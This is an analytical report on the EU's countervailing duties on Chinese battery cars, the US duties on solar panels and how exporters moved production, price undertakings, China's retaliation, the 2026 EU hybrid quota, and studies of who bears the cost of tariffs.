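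Some of the other benchmarks look less suitable. When a bank opens a credit line, it commits to lend up to a certain amount on request. Chinese banks did not charge the carmakers for this, so the Commission counted the missing fee as a benefit. It based the fee on the published rates of Metro Bank, a British bank, which were 1.25% to 1.75%. SAIC said those rates applied to credit lines below £60,000. Its own credit lines ran to billions of euros. China proposed fees of 0.25% to 1%, but the Commission found the evidence for them inadequate.

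The Commission used Taiwanese prices as its benchmark for land. China objected that buyers in Taiwan own their land, whereas companies in mainland China acquire only the right to use it for a number of years. SAIC suggested Malaysia or Thailand, which American investigators had used in earlier cases. The Commission kept Taiwan because it had many years of Taiwanese prices, while SAIC had supplied one year of prices for each country. The dispute was over about one percentage point of duty.

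Much more depended on batteries. The Commission first compared the prices carmakers paid in China with average prices elsewhere. It then decided that cheap Chinese exports had lowered prices in Europe and North America, and switched to prices in the rest of the Asia-Pacific region, which were higher. It adjusted the figures for 2023, when that region was short of batteries. BYD makes its own batteries, so the Commission looked instead at lithium iron phosphate, a battery material, and used China's export price as the benchmark.

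China argued that batteries were cheaper at home because of fierce competition in a very large market. The Commission thought the state was responsible. It cited industrial plans that called for lower battery costs, and said officials influenced suppliers through industry associations. On this view, even private companies such as CATL were carrying out government policy when they sold batteries cheaply, and no Chinese price could serve as a benchmark.

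The choice of a foreign benchmark is the most consequential judgment in the case. If Chinese suppliers have lower costs because they are larger or more efficient, their batteries will be cheaper than foreign ones even without a subsidy, but a foreign benchmark counts that advantage as part of the subsidy. The Commission's best evidence that efficiency alone doesn't explain the low prices is that suppliers consistently charged less at home than abroad. But the Commission also found that China made 43% more battery cells than it used, and a glut at home could also explain the lower domestic prices.

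### When firms or governments withhold information

Investigators cannot force a foreign company to share its records, but they can fill the gaps with "facts available", meaning other evidence on file. The result may be less favourable to the company than if it had cooperated. The European Commission often used facts available. China's government did not forward the Commission's questionnaires to the banks, and only one bank, EXIM, cooperated even in part. CATL also declined to answer.

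SAIC's case shows how much withholding information can raise a company's duty. The company refused to hand over some documents and blacked out parts of others, including board minutes. The Commission rejected its summary of battery purchases and used Geely's purchases instead, leaving out models unlike SAIC's. It also treated all of SAIC's grants as support for electric cars, although SAIC said its records showed some had other purposes. Grants added 8.2 percentage points to SAIC's duty but only 0.6 to that of BYD, which had documented its grants. SAIC pays 35.3%, the same rate as companies that did not cooperate at all, while BYD pays 17.0%. SAIC may have received more help than BYD, but the difference between their rates does not reliably measure how much more.

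China complained that this procedure reversed the burden of proof. The Commission replied that a government that owns or regulates its banks could easily have obtained the information. Without some penalty for silence, a heavily subsidised company would do best to say nothing. But the penalty makes the published rate harder to interpret, especially as an estimate of state support.

### Injury and its cause

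The Commission found a threat of injury to European producers, which requires a forecast. It did not conclude that they had already suffered material injury. Cars made in China rose from 3.5% of new battery-car registrations in the EU in 2020 to about 23% in the year to September 2023. The share of European-made cars fell from 70% to 65%, so on these figures other imports lost most of the share that Chinese-made cars gained. On the Commission's other measure, which counts sales and imports, the European share fell by nine percentage points.

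About two-thirds of the registered Chinese-made cars were Teslas or came from factories linked to European carmakers. The Commission expected Chinese-owned brands to account for the growth. Their share rose from 7.3% to 14.1% by the second quarter of 2024. China attributed the jump to customers buying before the duties took effect, which may well explain some of it.

The forecast also relied on spare capacity. The Commission estimated that Chinese battery-car factories were running at 64% of capacity and could make more than 9 million cars a year, compared with expected demand in China of 6.5 to 7 million in 2024. It took the utilisation rate from the 21 groups that had come forward and applied it to the rest of the industry. China said the leading producers were running at close to 90%, but did not supply better figures for the whole industry. Spare capacity makes more exports possible,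 but does not by itself show that prices were below cost.

Causation was the most difficult part. European producers lost 10.8% on their sales in the year under investigation, and China blamed their high costs. One company pointed out that Ford was losing money on electric cars in the United States, where there were no Chinese imports. The Commission answered that European producers might have lost money anyway, but their results would not have deteriorated as they did.

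The Commission supported this by comparing each quarter's losses with the Chinese market share two quarters earlier, because customers wait about six months for a car. Losses fell from 20.5% in the third quarter of 2023 to 13.1% and then 10.8%, while the earlier Chinese share fell from 24.5% to 22.1% and then 22.0%. The two series move together, but three quarters are very few, and production costs were also falling. The Commission thought that lower Chinese sales had helped European factories spread their fixed costs over more cars. The data fit that explanation and China's about equally well.

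### The vote and the appeal

On 4 October 2024, ten EU member states voted for the duties, five voted against and twelve abstained. The Commission could go ahead because blocking the proposal required a qualified majority against it, meaning at least 15 states with 65% of the EU's population. Germany, whose carmakers sell and build many cars in China, voted against, as Deloitte notes. The duties took effect at the end of that month for five years, according to *Electric vehicles from China*, a summary by the law firm CMS.

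China challenged the duties at the WTO in November 2024, and RegFollower expects no ruling before mid-2027. One disputed point is what counts as a "public body". A subsidy must come from a government, a public body, or a private company acting on government instructions. The Commission treated state-owned banks as public bodies and private banks as companies acting on government instructions. The US Trade Representative's submission to the panel, *European Union*, argues for a broad definition of "public body" based on control over public resources. A narrow definition would weaken the findings on cheap credit and some of those on cheap batteries and battery materials.

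### How the American procedure differs

The European Commission investigates both the subsidy and the injury. In the United States, the Commerce Department calculates the subsidy or dumping rate, while the International Trade Commission (ITC), an independent agency, decides whether the imports have injured an American industry or threaten to. A duty can last only if both agencies find against the imports. In January 2018 the ITC ended Boeing's case against the Canadian aircraft maker Bombardier, although Commerce had calculated duties of nearly 300%.

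In the United States, once both agencies agree, the duty follows without a political vote. The EU must also consider whether a duty would harm its wider interests, including those of buyers, which American law does not require. American importers face more uncertainty afterwards, because they pay a deposit when the goods arrive and Commerce may calculate the final rate in a later review, which can bring a refund or a further bill. The EU fixes its rate in advance, though importers can apply for a refund if they can show that the exporter's subsidy was smaller than the duty.

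### Tariffs that need no subsidy calculation

A government that finds this procedure too slow, or doubts it would produce a high enough rate, can use other laws. The United States imposed its 2018 solar tariff under its safeguard law, Section 201 of the Trade Act of 1974. Under this law, the ITC must find that rising imports are a substantial cause of serious injury, and the president then decides on the remedy.

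Section 301 of the same act covers foreign government practices that are "unreasonable" or discriminatory and that burden American commerce. The US Trade Representative investigates and can impose tariffs without finding that a particular industry was injured. The US used this law in 2024 to put a 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars. It did so by raising tariffs that followed a 2018 finding about China's treatment of foreign technology, so no official had to calculate how much subsidy BYD or SAIC had received. The EU calculated a figure of 17.0% for BYD.

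In 2026 the Trade Representative opened Section 301 investigations into excess manufacturing capacity in China and other economies. The complaint in these investigations is the surplus capacity itself. The flexibility of Section 301 carries a legal risk. In 2020 a WTO panel ruled against the original Section 301 tariffs on China, but the United States appealed to an appeals body that no longer had enough members to hear the case.

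Under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, the Commerce Department investigates whether imports threaten national security, and the president can then restrict them. The department opened a case on polysilicon in July 2025 that continued into 2026. Polysilicon is used in computer chips as well as solar panels, which makes a security argument easier to make than it would be for panels alone. A Section 232 case does not depend on how much support a producer received or whether its prices covered its costs.

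### Whether subsidised firms attract more duties

The EU case shows how investigators set a duty based on state support, but not how often subsidised exporters face one. *Industrial Policy and Retaliatory Protection under the WTO* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) matches Chinese company and customs records with anti-dumping and anti-subsidy cases from 2000 to 2016. Foreign governments opened 964 investigations of Chinese goods in those years, and 769 led to duties. The paper measures subsidies as a share of each company's output and compares companies that exported similar products to the same country.

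An extra percentage point of subsidy raised the chance that an investigation would end in a duty by about 0.3 points. When a duty was imposed, the extra point of subsidy raised its rate by about 0.36 points. Heavily subsidised companies were also less likely to obtain a rate of their own, which is usually lower than the general one. But subsidies did not significantly affect whether a product came under investigation.

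When products that nobody investigated are included, each extra percentage point of subsidy raised the expected duty by only 0.16 points. Subsidies averaged 13% of output for state-owned companies and 4% for private ones, which implies extra duties of about 2 points and 0.6 points respectively. Feng and colleagues conclude that the rules do little to deter Chinese subsidies in general, though they can be costly for the most heavily subsidised exporters.

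They also estimate that duties cancelled about a quarter of the revenue growth that companies under investigation gained from subsidies. That figure is less certain because it comes from comparing two estimates with wide margins of error. Cheap loans and land had no detectable effect on the outcome of cases in these data, which end in 2016. Investigators in the EU car case counted both, along with batteries sold below the benchmark price. A company with few direct grants may therefore face a larger duty today than the older evidence suggests.

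### What an investigation needs

An anti-subsidy investigation needs a defined product, a price, a border, a domestic industry and records. In the European Commission's investigation of electric cars from China, the product was new cars that carry up to nine people and are propelled only by electric motors. China wanted to exclude cars with a range extender, a small engine that recharges the battery, but the Commission included them. It excluded plug-in hybrids, whose engines can drive the wheels. The price was the value of each car on arrival, and customs officers could identify the maker and collect the duty at the border. According to the Commission's *EU Commission imposes countervailing duties on imports of battery electric vehicles (BEVs)*, an importer without the required invoice pays the highest rate.

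The domestic industry consisted of all companies that made battery cars in the EU, whoever owned the factories. Tesla was therefore part of the industry the duties protected and also one of the exporters that had to pay them. Records had to link loans, grants and purchases to particular companies and cars in enough detail for investigators to check them against the accounts.

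## How exporters and governments responded to the duties

Because a duty applies to a defined product from a named country, an exporter can legally avoid it by making the product elsewhere or selling a slightly different one. Chinese solar companies mostly moved production, while Chinese carmakers sold more hybrids in Europe. Some companies in both industries built factories inside the protected markets. Governments negotiated over minimum prices and quotas, and China imposed its own duties on goods including polysilicon and brandy.

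### How American duties followed the solar factories

The first American duty orders, in December 2012, covered solar cells made in China and panels that contained them. Trina's anti-dumping duty was 18.32%, while companies that had not shown they were independent of the Chinese state faced 249.96%. Anti-subsidy duties added about 15 percentage points. The orders based a panel's origin on where its cells were made, so a panel assembled in China from Taiwanese cells owed neither duty, and Chinese companies started buying cells in Taiwan.

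SolarWorld, the German-owned manufacturer behind the first case, brought another at the end of 2013. The orders that followed in February 2015 covered cells from Taiwan and panels that Chinese factories assembled from foreign cells. By then Chinese companies were building cell and panel factories in Southeast Asia, where neither set of orders applied.

American manufacturers next asked for a safeguard, which covers imports from nearly everywhere and so leaves exporters few countries to move production to. The tariff began at 30% in February 2018 and fell to 15% in its fourth year. President Biden extended it to February 2026 at just under 15%. But a quota of cells entered free of the tariff each year, and from 2019 the government exempted two-sided panels, with some interruptions, until 2024. Two-sided panels were a niche product at first but soon became the normal choice for large solar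 farms.

By 2024 Cambodia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam supplied about three-quarters of American panel imports. The Commerce Department first tried to extend its old duties on Chinese panels to imports from these countries. American law allows this when a company circumvents a duty by doing only minor processing in another country, and in August 2023 the department found that five of the eight companies it examined were circumventing the duties. But it treated a panel as Chinese only if the wafers and at least three of six other components came from China, so a company could avoid the duties by buying wafers elsewhere. Biden had also waived these duties until June 2024 so that solar developers would not run short of panels.

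In April 2024 American manufacturers therefore brought dumping and subsidy cases against the four countries. The Commerce Department had just changed its rules so that it could count subsidies from one government to a factory in another country, and it counted Chinese support for the Southeast Asian plants. The orders took effect in June 2025. Combined rates were about 42% for Jinko's panels from Malaysia, 375% for Trina's from Thailand, and more than 3,500% for some Cambodian producers, which had stopped cooperating. The lowest rate, 14.64%, went to the Malaysian factory of Qcells, a Korean-owned company that belonged to the group that brought the case.

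Importers had already begun to buy elsewhere. India, Indonesia and Laos together sold the United States $289 million of solar products in 2022 and $1.6 billion in 2024. American manufacturers filed a case against them in July 2025, and the Commerce Department announced final rates in September 2026. Reuters' *US Commerce Department finalizes steep duties on solar imports* (2026) gives anti-dumping margins of 123.04% for India, 94.36% for Indonesia and 65.43% for Laos. Ojha's *US finalises AD/CVD duties on solar cell imports* (2026) gives the highest combined rate as 268.06%, for Indonesia. The department based India's dumping margin on "adverse facts available", the American version of the rule that raised SAIC's duty in Europe. The International Trade Commission found injury on 14 October, and the department issued the orders in November, as Law360's *Commerce Orders India, Indonesia, Laos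 Solar Cell Duties* reports.

| Start | Coverage | Anti-dumping duty | Anti-subsidy duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | Chinese cells, and panels containing them | 18.32–249.96% | 14.78–15.97% |
| February 2015 | Panels assembled in China from foreign cells | 26.71–165.04% | 27.64–49.79% |
| February 2015 | Taiwanese cells | 11.45–27.55% | none |
| February 2018 | Cells and panels from nearly all countries | safeguard tariff of 30%, falling to 15% | – |
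| June 2025 | Cambodia, Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam | 0–271.28% | 14.64–3,403.96% |
| November 2026 | India, Indonesia, Laos | 65.43–123.04% | 73.2–173.7% |

Tim Brightbill, the manufacturers' lawyer, said the October finding closed a "route that many Chinese-owned companies" had used to get around tariffs (DiGangi, 2026, *Solar imports from India, Indonesia, Laos injured US manufacturers*). His description fits Indonesia and Laos better than India, whose largest exporters include Mundra Solar, part of the Indian conglomerate Adani. The cases have affected both Chinese companies that moved from country to country and the local rivals that took their place.

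Timing favors the exporters. The latest case took 16 months from petition to orders, and a company can equip a cell factory in about the same time, partly because it can ship machines from an old plant to a new one. Toyo, a manufacturer with a factory in Vietnam, opened one in Ethiopia in 2025. Brightbill told Reuters that his clients would pursue offenders "wherever they move next", and he is probably right to expect another move after each order.

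### From battery cars to hybrids

The EU left plug-in hybrids out of its case on battery cars, so importers pay only the ordinary 10% tariff on them. On a BYD battery car worth €20,000 at the border, the importer owes €5,400, made up of the €2,000 tariff and €3,400 for BYD's 17% duty. On a hybrid of the same value, the importer owes only the €2,000. SAIC, whose duty is 35.3%, has an even stronger reason to switch to hybrids.

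China's plug-in hybrid exports to the EU grew by 155% in 2025, while its battery car exports grew by 12%, according to customs data in Sina Auto's *中欧经贸磋商就混动/电动汽车达成共识* (2026). In the first four months of 2026, the EU imported €3.18 billion of hybrids and €2.81 billion of battery cars from China, the first time hybrids had led. Popa (2026) reports in *China's car exports beat last year's record with four months to go* that Chinese brands took 28% of Europe's plug-in hybrid market in the first half of the year. BYD's Seal U pushed Volkswagen's Tiguan down to fourth place.

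newmobility.news' *Europe on final straight-line for tariffs on PHEVs made in China* (2026) argues that the EU set out to punish Chinese electric cars and instead "created a market" for Chinese plug-in hybrids. The timing fits, and so does the incentive. But carmakers in China had another reason to export whatever they could. Car sales there fell by 25.6% in August 2026 from a year earlier, while exports rose by 67.1%. Chinese plug-in hybrids also sold well in Britain, which had imposed no extra duty on Chinese battery cars. The duty probably explains much of the preference for hybrids over battery cars in the EU, and rather less of the overall surge.

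The European Commission created this gap in 2023, when it left hybrids out of its definition of the product. China sold few hybrids in Europe then, so it would have been difficult to show that they were causing injury. Because an investigation examines a period that has already ended, carmakers can respond by changing what they export next. In June 2026, after the gap had become obvious, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the Commission was preparing duties on Chinese plug-in hybrids too, at lower rates than those on battery cars.

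### Factories inside the tariff wall

The EU duty depends on where a car is built, so European companies pay it on cars they ship from Chinese factories, while Chinese companies can avoid it by building in Europe. BYD announced a factory in Szeged, Hungary, in December 2023, two months after the Commission opened its investigation. The plant was due to reach mass production by the end of 2026, about a year later than BYD had first planned.

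When a Chinese carmaker builds cars in Europe, Europe gains jobs and tax revenue, which are part of what it wanted from the duty. But European carmakers still face the same competitor, and much of the supply chain may stay in China because the plant can import its batteries and other parts. EU law allows the Commission to extend a duty to parts if a factory does little more than assemble them, but a plant that stamps, welds and paints car bodies is much harder to challenge on those grounds.

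Beijing has tried to use these investments as leverage. After the October 2024 vote on the duties, it reportedly told carmakers to pause large projects in member states that had voted in favour. Hungary had voted against. An EU law in force since 2023 lets the Commission investigate foreign subsidies to companies operating in the EU, so moving production to Europe would not necessarily prevent the EU from acting against a subsidy. In 2025 the Commission reportedly began a preliminary review of whether Chinese state support had helped pay for the Szeged plant.

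Chinese solar companies could avoid US import duties by making panels in the United States, but that did not ensure they could compete there. Jinko opened a panel factory in Florida after the 2018 safeguard, and several Chinese rivals later built their own. Trina started production in Texas in November 2024 and agreed within days to sell the plant to Freyr, a battery company with no Chinese parent. In 2025 Congress denied federal manufacturing tax credits to companies under Chinese control. Without the credits, a Chinese owner would have struggled to match its competitors' prices.

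### Minimum prices for panels and cars

An exporter that cannot move or change its product can offer a price undertaking. The EU's largest price undertaking began in 2013. The Commission had imposed provisional duties of 11.8% on Chinese solar panels, and the duties were due to rise to an average of 47.6% two months later. Germany opposed them. In August the EU and China agreed on a minimum price of €0.56 per watt and a limit of about 7 gigawatts a year. About 90 exporters joined, and the rest paid the full duties.

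The agreement was hard to enforce because panel prices kept falling. Once a panel sold for 45 cents elsewhere, both the exporter and its European customer stood to gain from a secret discount. They could put the official price on the invoice, which is all customs officers see, and return the difference through a rebate, free equipment or a cheap service contract. Some exporters could also ship Chinese panels through another country and declare a false origin.

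In 2015 the Commission expelled three companies, Canadian Solar, ET Solar and ReneSola, for breaching the agreement. Other large exporters, including Trina, left voluntarily because they could supply Europe from factories outside China. In 2016 the Commission extended the duties to panels shipped from Malaysia and Taiwan, exempting genuine local producers. In 2017 it replaced the agreement with a schedule of falling minimum prices, and in September 2018 it let all the measures lapse.

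The Commission's guidance of January 2026 on minimum prices for electric cars seems designed to avoid a repeat. CMS's *Battery Electric Vehicles from China* describes two ways to calculate the minimum. An exporter can add the duty to its own prices at the EU border during the original investigation, so a car that arrived at €20,000 and owes a 20% duty would have a minimum of €24,000. Or it can use the EU price of a comparable car that received no subsidy. Each model and configuration needs its own minimum, because a single price for all cars would be meaningless.

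The guidance particularly emphasizes cross-compensation, in which an exporter charges the minimum price for one product but gives the buyer a discount on another to make up for it. Suppose BYD sells a dealer a battery car at the €24,000 minimum, then takes €4,000 off the price of a hybrid. A company that sells only one type of car cannot do this, but most Chinese exporters sell several. The Commission therefore encouraged offers with annual limits on volume, and said it would also consider promises to invest in the EU.

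In February 2026, the European Commission accepted its first minimum-price offer in the electric vehicle case, from a factory that Volkswagen controls in the Chinese province of Anhui. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/328* (2026) covers one model, the Cupra Tavascan, which Volkswagen's Spanish subsidiary SEAT imports. The factory had not yet made the car during the original investigation, so the Commission had no earlier prices to use. It instead took the production cost of a comparable Volkswagen built in the EU, added a reasonable profit and adjusted for differences in design and equipment.

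Under the other conditions, Volkswagen Anhui can export only a fixed number of Tavascans a year, only to SEAT, and no other battery cars to the EU. It has also promised not to sell SEAT any hybrids or petrol cars. Each shipment receives a code that customs officers can scan, and SEAT reports its resale prices every quarter. If Volkswagen breaks the terms, the duty applies again, and importers may owe it on cars that have already arrived. Volkswagen also promised to invest in electric cars in the EU, which the Commission counted in favour of the offer although the investments do not affect the price of a Tavascan.

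This arrangement covers one exporter, one importer and one model, so it is much easier to supervise than the solar agreement. Cars are also easier than panels to trace to their final buyers. But the terms suit a European group that already builds in Europe most of the cars it sells there. Under the same terms, BYD would have to stop selling hybrids through the importer that handles its electric cars, or persuade the Commission that it could monitor both.

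China objected to separate deals with individual companies because its exporters had already proposed a collective one through their chamber of commerce. The European Commission said in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/330* (2026) that it could not have discriminated against anyone, because Volkswagen had made the only formal offer it had received since imposing the duties. In October 2026 the two sides were still discussing minimum prices for other carmakers.

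### Retaliation

China has answered duties on its exports with investigations of its own, usually into products that matter to a particular government or industry. In the solar dispute it chose polysilicon, and in January 2014 it imposed anti-dumping duties of up to 57% on American producers, whose main customers were Chinese wafer makers. REC Silicon, which had lost most of its access to China, stopped making solar-grade polysilicon at its plant in Washington state in 2019. The American duties thus helped one part of the country's solar industry but indirectly deprived another of its largest market.

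China treated Europe more mildly after the EU agreed to the minimum price for panels. The German polysilicon maker Wacker avoided Chinese duties by accepting a minimum price of its own. Beijing had announced an investigation of European wine the day after the EU's provisional solar duties, but the investigation ended in 2014 without any duty. The wine case gave wine-producing countries a reason to want the solar dispute settled, even though it had no economic connection with solar panels.

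Beijing used the same method in the car dispute. It opened investigations into European brandy, dairy products and pork, which Ji and Xu describe as its response to the EU's case (*‘Soft landing’: China, EU see progress in EV trade dispute*). The final brandy duties, in July 2025, ranged from 27.7% to 34.9%, although the largest cognac houses avoided them by agreeing to minimum prices. Duties of 4.9% to 19.8% on pork and up to 11.7% on dairy products followed. France, which had voted for the car duties, accounts for about 90% of the EU's brandy exports to China, according to AsiaOne's *China, EU strike deal to halve Chinese hybrid exports* (2026).

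China's duties on brandy and pork came too late to change the EU's vote of October 2024, and the EU has not withdrawn its own duties. They did give China something to trade in later talks, though each hurt only one industry. China gained more leverage by licensing exports of rare earths and the magnets made from them. European carmakers need these magnets for electric motors and cannot easily buy them elsewhere, so a delayed shipment can stop a car factory.

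### The hybrid quota

The EU and China reached a broader deal in Beijing on 9 October 2026. China agreed to moderate its hybrid exports, cut import duties on about €4 billion of European goods such as car parts and olive oil, and smooth the licensing of rare earths. The EU agreed that its restriction would not single out China and China's quota would be at least as large as any other country's.

The EU then used the safeguard procedure to put the deal into effect. It opened an investigation on 30 October, according to the WTO's *EU launches safeguard investigation on certain new hybrid vehicles* (2026), and announced provisional quotas 25 days later. By comparison, the anti-subsidy case on battery cars had taken nine months to reach provisional duties. The quotas took effect on 1 December and can last 200 days. A decision on longer measures is due by the end of July 2027, unless the Commission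 extends the deadline by two months.

The quotas cover mild, full and plug-in hybrids. The Brussels Times' *EU imposes hybrid car import quotas, warning of 'serious injury' to industry* (2026) reports that each large supplier received its 2025 volume plus a little over 15%. China can send 192,000 cars in the 200 days, equivalent to 350,000 a year, while Japan can send 171,000 and Türkiye 126,000. A carmaker can pay a tariff and keep shipping, but EUbusiness' *Commission imposes provisional import quotas on hybrid cars* (2026) notes that imports above these quotas cannot enter.

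Whether the quota cuts Chinese exports depends on the baseline. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said the deal could reduce them by more than half. His estimate compares the quota with a forecast of up to 800,000 Chinese hybrids in 2026, reported in AFP's *EU officially limits imports of Chinese hybrid vehicles* (2026). *China, EU hybrid auto trade deal secures export growth* (Ma and Tao, 2026), a Global Times article, compares the quota with the 302,000 Chinese hybrids the EU imported in 2025, which would allow exports to grow by 16%.

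Recent trade is the best guide to the effect of the EU's quota on imported hybrids. In July 2026 the EU imported 50,408 plug-in hybrids from China, an annual rate of about 605,000 before counting other hybrids. If July was typical, the quota would cut that trade by at least 40%. July may not have been typical, because Leggett (2026) reports in *Potential impacts of the recently announced EU quota on imported hybrid vehicles* that imports from Chinese brands jumped in the third quarter ahead of the expected restrictions.

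The choice of base year greatly affected China's quota. Chen Huiqing, an official of China's machinery exporters' chamber, said that the EU had first proposed the usual average of the previous three years. That would have given China 70,000 cars a year and Japan 257,000, according to Li (2026), in *China clinches top hybrid car export quota under EU’s provisional measures*. By negotiating before the investigation opened, China obtained five times as much. Japan, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Türkiye complained at the WTO that the EU had consulted one supplier separately and decided the result in advance. The sequence of events strongly supports their complaint, although their own quotas also exceed their 2025 exports.

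A limit on the number of cars, unlike a percentage duty, gives exporters a reason to send more expensive ones. The Chinese chamber is discussing an agreement among carmakers to plan their shipments, and Chen expects the agreement to favour models with higher margins. European buyers may then see fewer cheap hybrids than the total number of cars suggests. Stumpf reports in *BYD's Price War Has Arrived In Europe* that BYD was still discounting heavily in November, cutting German prices on ten models, some by about 40% before subsidies. The approaching quota cannot explain all of these cuts, since they included battery cars.

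The Commission attributed the surge in hybrids partly to trade restrictions in other large markets. On this account, barriers such as the American tariffs diverted cars to Europe, which then put up its own barrier. Cars kept out of Europe may now go to countries with lower tariffs.

### Canada's opening to Chinese electric cars

In October 2024, Canada copied the American tariff of 100% on Chinese electric cars. China responded with duties on Canadian farm goods, including 100% on canola oil and, from August 2025, a deposit of 75.8% on canola seed. Canola is one of Canada's most valuable crops, and China had been a major buyer of the seed.

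In January 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney agreed to admit up to 49,000 Chinese electric cars a year at the ordinary tariff of 6.1%, rising to about 70,000 within five years. In return China was to lower its duties on canola seed to around 15%. China's retaliation seems to have worked better against Canada than against Europe, probably because Canada was also in a trade dispute with the United States and needed other customers. The first-year quota is under 3% of the Canadian car market, so the risk to local factories is limited. Tesla, which can ship cars from Shanghai, has benefited most so far. President Trump threatened Canada with a 100% tariff if it pursued closer trade with China, so a country that lowers its barriers to Chinese cars may also have to consider how Washington will respond.

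### Where the WTO cases stand

WTO rulings have done little to change these measures. In 2012 China challenged American anti-subsidy duties on solar panels and more than a dozen other products. The Appellate Body, then the WTO's highest court, faulted the American methods in 2014 and 2019, including how the United States decided which foreign companies count as public bodies. In 2022 an arbitrator authorised China to retaliate against up to $645 million of American trade a year, but the duties on Chinese panels stayed in place throughout the dispute.

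In September 2021, a panel rejected all of China's claims against the 2018 solar safeguard. China appealed to the defunct Appellate Body, as the United States had done in the dispute over its Section 301 tariffs, so the ruling has no final legal force.

The pending case over the EU's duties on battery cars may have more practical effect than the solar cases, because neither side can leave a ruling unresolved by appealing it. China and the EU both belong to a group of countries that send appeals to arbitration while the Appellate Body is out of action. The EU has brought its own case against China's brandy duties. China has not challenged the hybrid quota, but Xinhua's *China vows to safeguard rights, interests of domestic industries* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry as reserving the right to do so and to seek compensation.

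### What happened to volumes

The American solar duties reduced direct imports from China to a small fraction of the total, but imports from other countries grew. Although the government wanted fewer imports, total imports rose for most of the period between 2012 and 2024. The country installed about 3.3 gigawatts of solar power in 2012 and almost 50 gigawatts in 2024, most of it with imported panels. Imports might have grown faster without the duties.

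The effect of the European solar measures is harder to judge. Installations fell steeply after 2011 and roughly doubled in 2019, the first full year after the minimum price ended. But governments had cut their support for solar power in the earlier years, and panel prices dropped worldwide in 2018 when China reduced its subsidies. The end of the minimum price probably contributed to the recovery, but it is unclear how much.

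The evidence on cars in 2025 conflicts. CMS reports that registrations of Chinese brands' battery cars in Europe declined after the duties began. Chinese customs data show that exports of battery cars to the EU rose by 12% that year, but this figure includes Teslas and other foreign brands made in China. AsiaOne reports that exports were growing again by October 2026 despite the duties. The duties may well have slowed exports of battery cars, since hybrid exports grew much faster, but some of those hybrids probably replaced battery cars that the same companies would otherwise have sent.

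Total exports of Chinese-built cars did not slow in the same way. Ma and Tao report that China sent about 1.009 million vehicles to the EU in 2025, 30.4% more than in 2024. BYD registered 206,002 cars in the EU in the first nine months of 2026, up 154.4%, according to EconoTimes' *BYD Cuts Prices on Several Models in Germany by Nearly 40%* (2026). An extra duty of 17% on one type of car evidently did not keep the company out of the EU market.

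Higher barriers did limit imports. Tesla stopped shipping cars from Shanghai to Canada when Canada imposed its 100% tariff, and hardly any Chinese brands have entered the American market, where a ban on Chinese software in connected cars now reinforces the tariff. However, Chinese brands sold almost no electric cars in the United States before 2024 either, so the American tariff mostly prevented future sales.

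## Who gained and who lost in the importing countries

American solar duties cost buyers and installers far more than they earned for American manufacturers. Most of the new American panel factories came later, when the government began paying companies for each panel they made in the country. The evidence on electric cars is more favorable to tariffs, especially moderate ones whose revenue goes to domestic producers. But the main studies of both industries leave out learning and security of supply, which are among the strongest reasons for protecting them.

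### How a duty is divided

The incidence of a tariff is the way its costs and benefits fall on different groups. These include buyers, domestic producers, foreign producers, the treasury, and the installers or dealers who stand between the factory and the customer. Much depends on pass-through:

pass-through = change in the buyer's price ÷ tariff per unit

Suppose a country buys 1,200 solar panels a year at $100 each, 1,000 of them imported. It puts a $20 tariff on each imported panel, and the price rises to $115. Buyers therefore pay $15 of the $20 tariff, a pass-through of 0.75. Imports fall to 800. Domestic manufacturers, who can now also charge $115, raise their sales from 200 to 250.

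Buyers lose about $16,900, mostly because they pay $15 more for each of the 1,050 panels they still buy. The treasury collects $16,000, and domestic manufacturers gain about $3,400. Leaving installers aside, the country comes out roughly $2,500 ahead. This gain comes at the expense of foreign manufacturers, who keep only $95 per panel after the tariff. If the price had risen by the full $20, foreign manufacturers would have absorbed none of the tariff and the country would have come out behind.

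Pass-through can also exceed one if sellers have market power. Suppose a single installer serves a town, and each 1% increase in its price reduces its sales by 3%. Its most profitable price is then one and a half times its cost, so a tariff that adds $10 to its cost adds $15 to the price. If demand instead followed a straight line, with buyers becoming more sensitive as the price rose, the same installer would raise its price by only $5.

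### What the American solar duties did

In *The Incidence of the US-China Solar Trade War*, Wang and Houde (2026) studied home solar systems installed between 2012 and 2018. They estimated how households choose among systems, then modelled how manufacturers set panel prices and installers add their own margin. They simulated the market with and without the anti-dumping and anti-subsidy duties on Chinese companies. The detailed figures are in the working version, Houde and Wang (2024).

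*Strategic Avoidance and the Welfare Impacts of U.S. Solar Panel Tariffs* (Gerarden, Bollinger and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole American market, including the solar farms that use most of the panels. According to its data on where each manufacturer made its panels, Chinese companies made 5% of theirs outside China in 2012 and 20% in 2019, and those exposed to American duties moved more production than those that were not. American panel prices also rose relative to prices elsewhere. The paper estimates the effects of the 2014 duties and the 2018 safeguard using a model in which manufacturers choose how much to sell in the United States and which factories to supply it from.

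| Gain or loss from the tariffs | Houde and Wang: sample of home systems, 2012–2018 | Gerarden and colleagues: whole market, 2014–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| American buyers | −$413 million | −$6.9 billion |
| American installers | −$342 million | not estimated |
| American manufacturers | +$9 million | +$1.6 billion |
| Chinese manufacturers | −$356 million | −$2.0 billion |
| Tariff revenue | +$508 million | +$4.2 billion |

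In the residential solar market, installers lost about $40 for every dollar that American manufacturers gained from the tariffs. Without the tariffs, households would have installed 24.7% more solar capacity. Even after counting tariff revenue, the United States lost about $240 million on the systems in the sample, not including the harm from extra carbon emissions. The sample covers about a fifth of residential capacity, so the national loss was probably several times larger.

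Houde and Wang estimate average pass-through at 1.16, meaning that each dollar of tariff added $1.16 to the price of an installed system. Installers had larger margins where a few companies dominated the local market, which fits the market-power explanation. But the 1.16 comes from a simulation that depends on the estimated shape of demand, not from comparing prices before and after a duty. The main simulation assumes that Chinese companies paid the official rates in full. When Houde and Wang halved the rates to allow for avoidance, the gains and losses fell by about half, but pass-through stayed the same.

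The figures in Gerarden and colleagues look much lower, at 0.44 for the 2014 duties and 0.67 after the 2018 safeguard, but they measure something different, the percentage change in the wholesale price of panels for each percentage point of average tariff. The increase makes sense because the safeguard covered nearly all countries, leaving fewer untaxed panels to hold prices down.

Moving production from China to Southeast Asia frustrated the officials who set the duties, but without the move American buyers would have lost $8.3 billion instead of $6.9 billion. Panels cost more to make in Southeast Asia, though, so some of what buyers still paid covered that extra cost instead of going to the US Treasury as duties.

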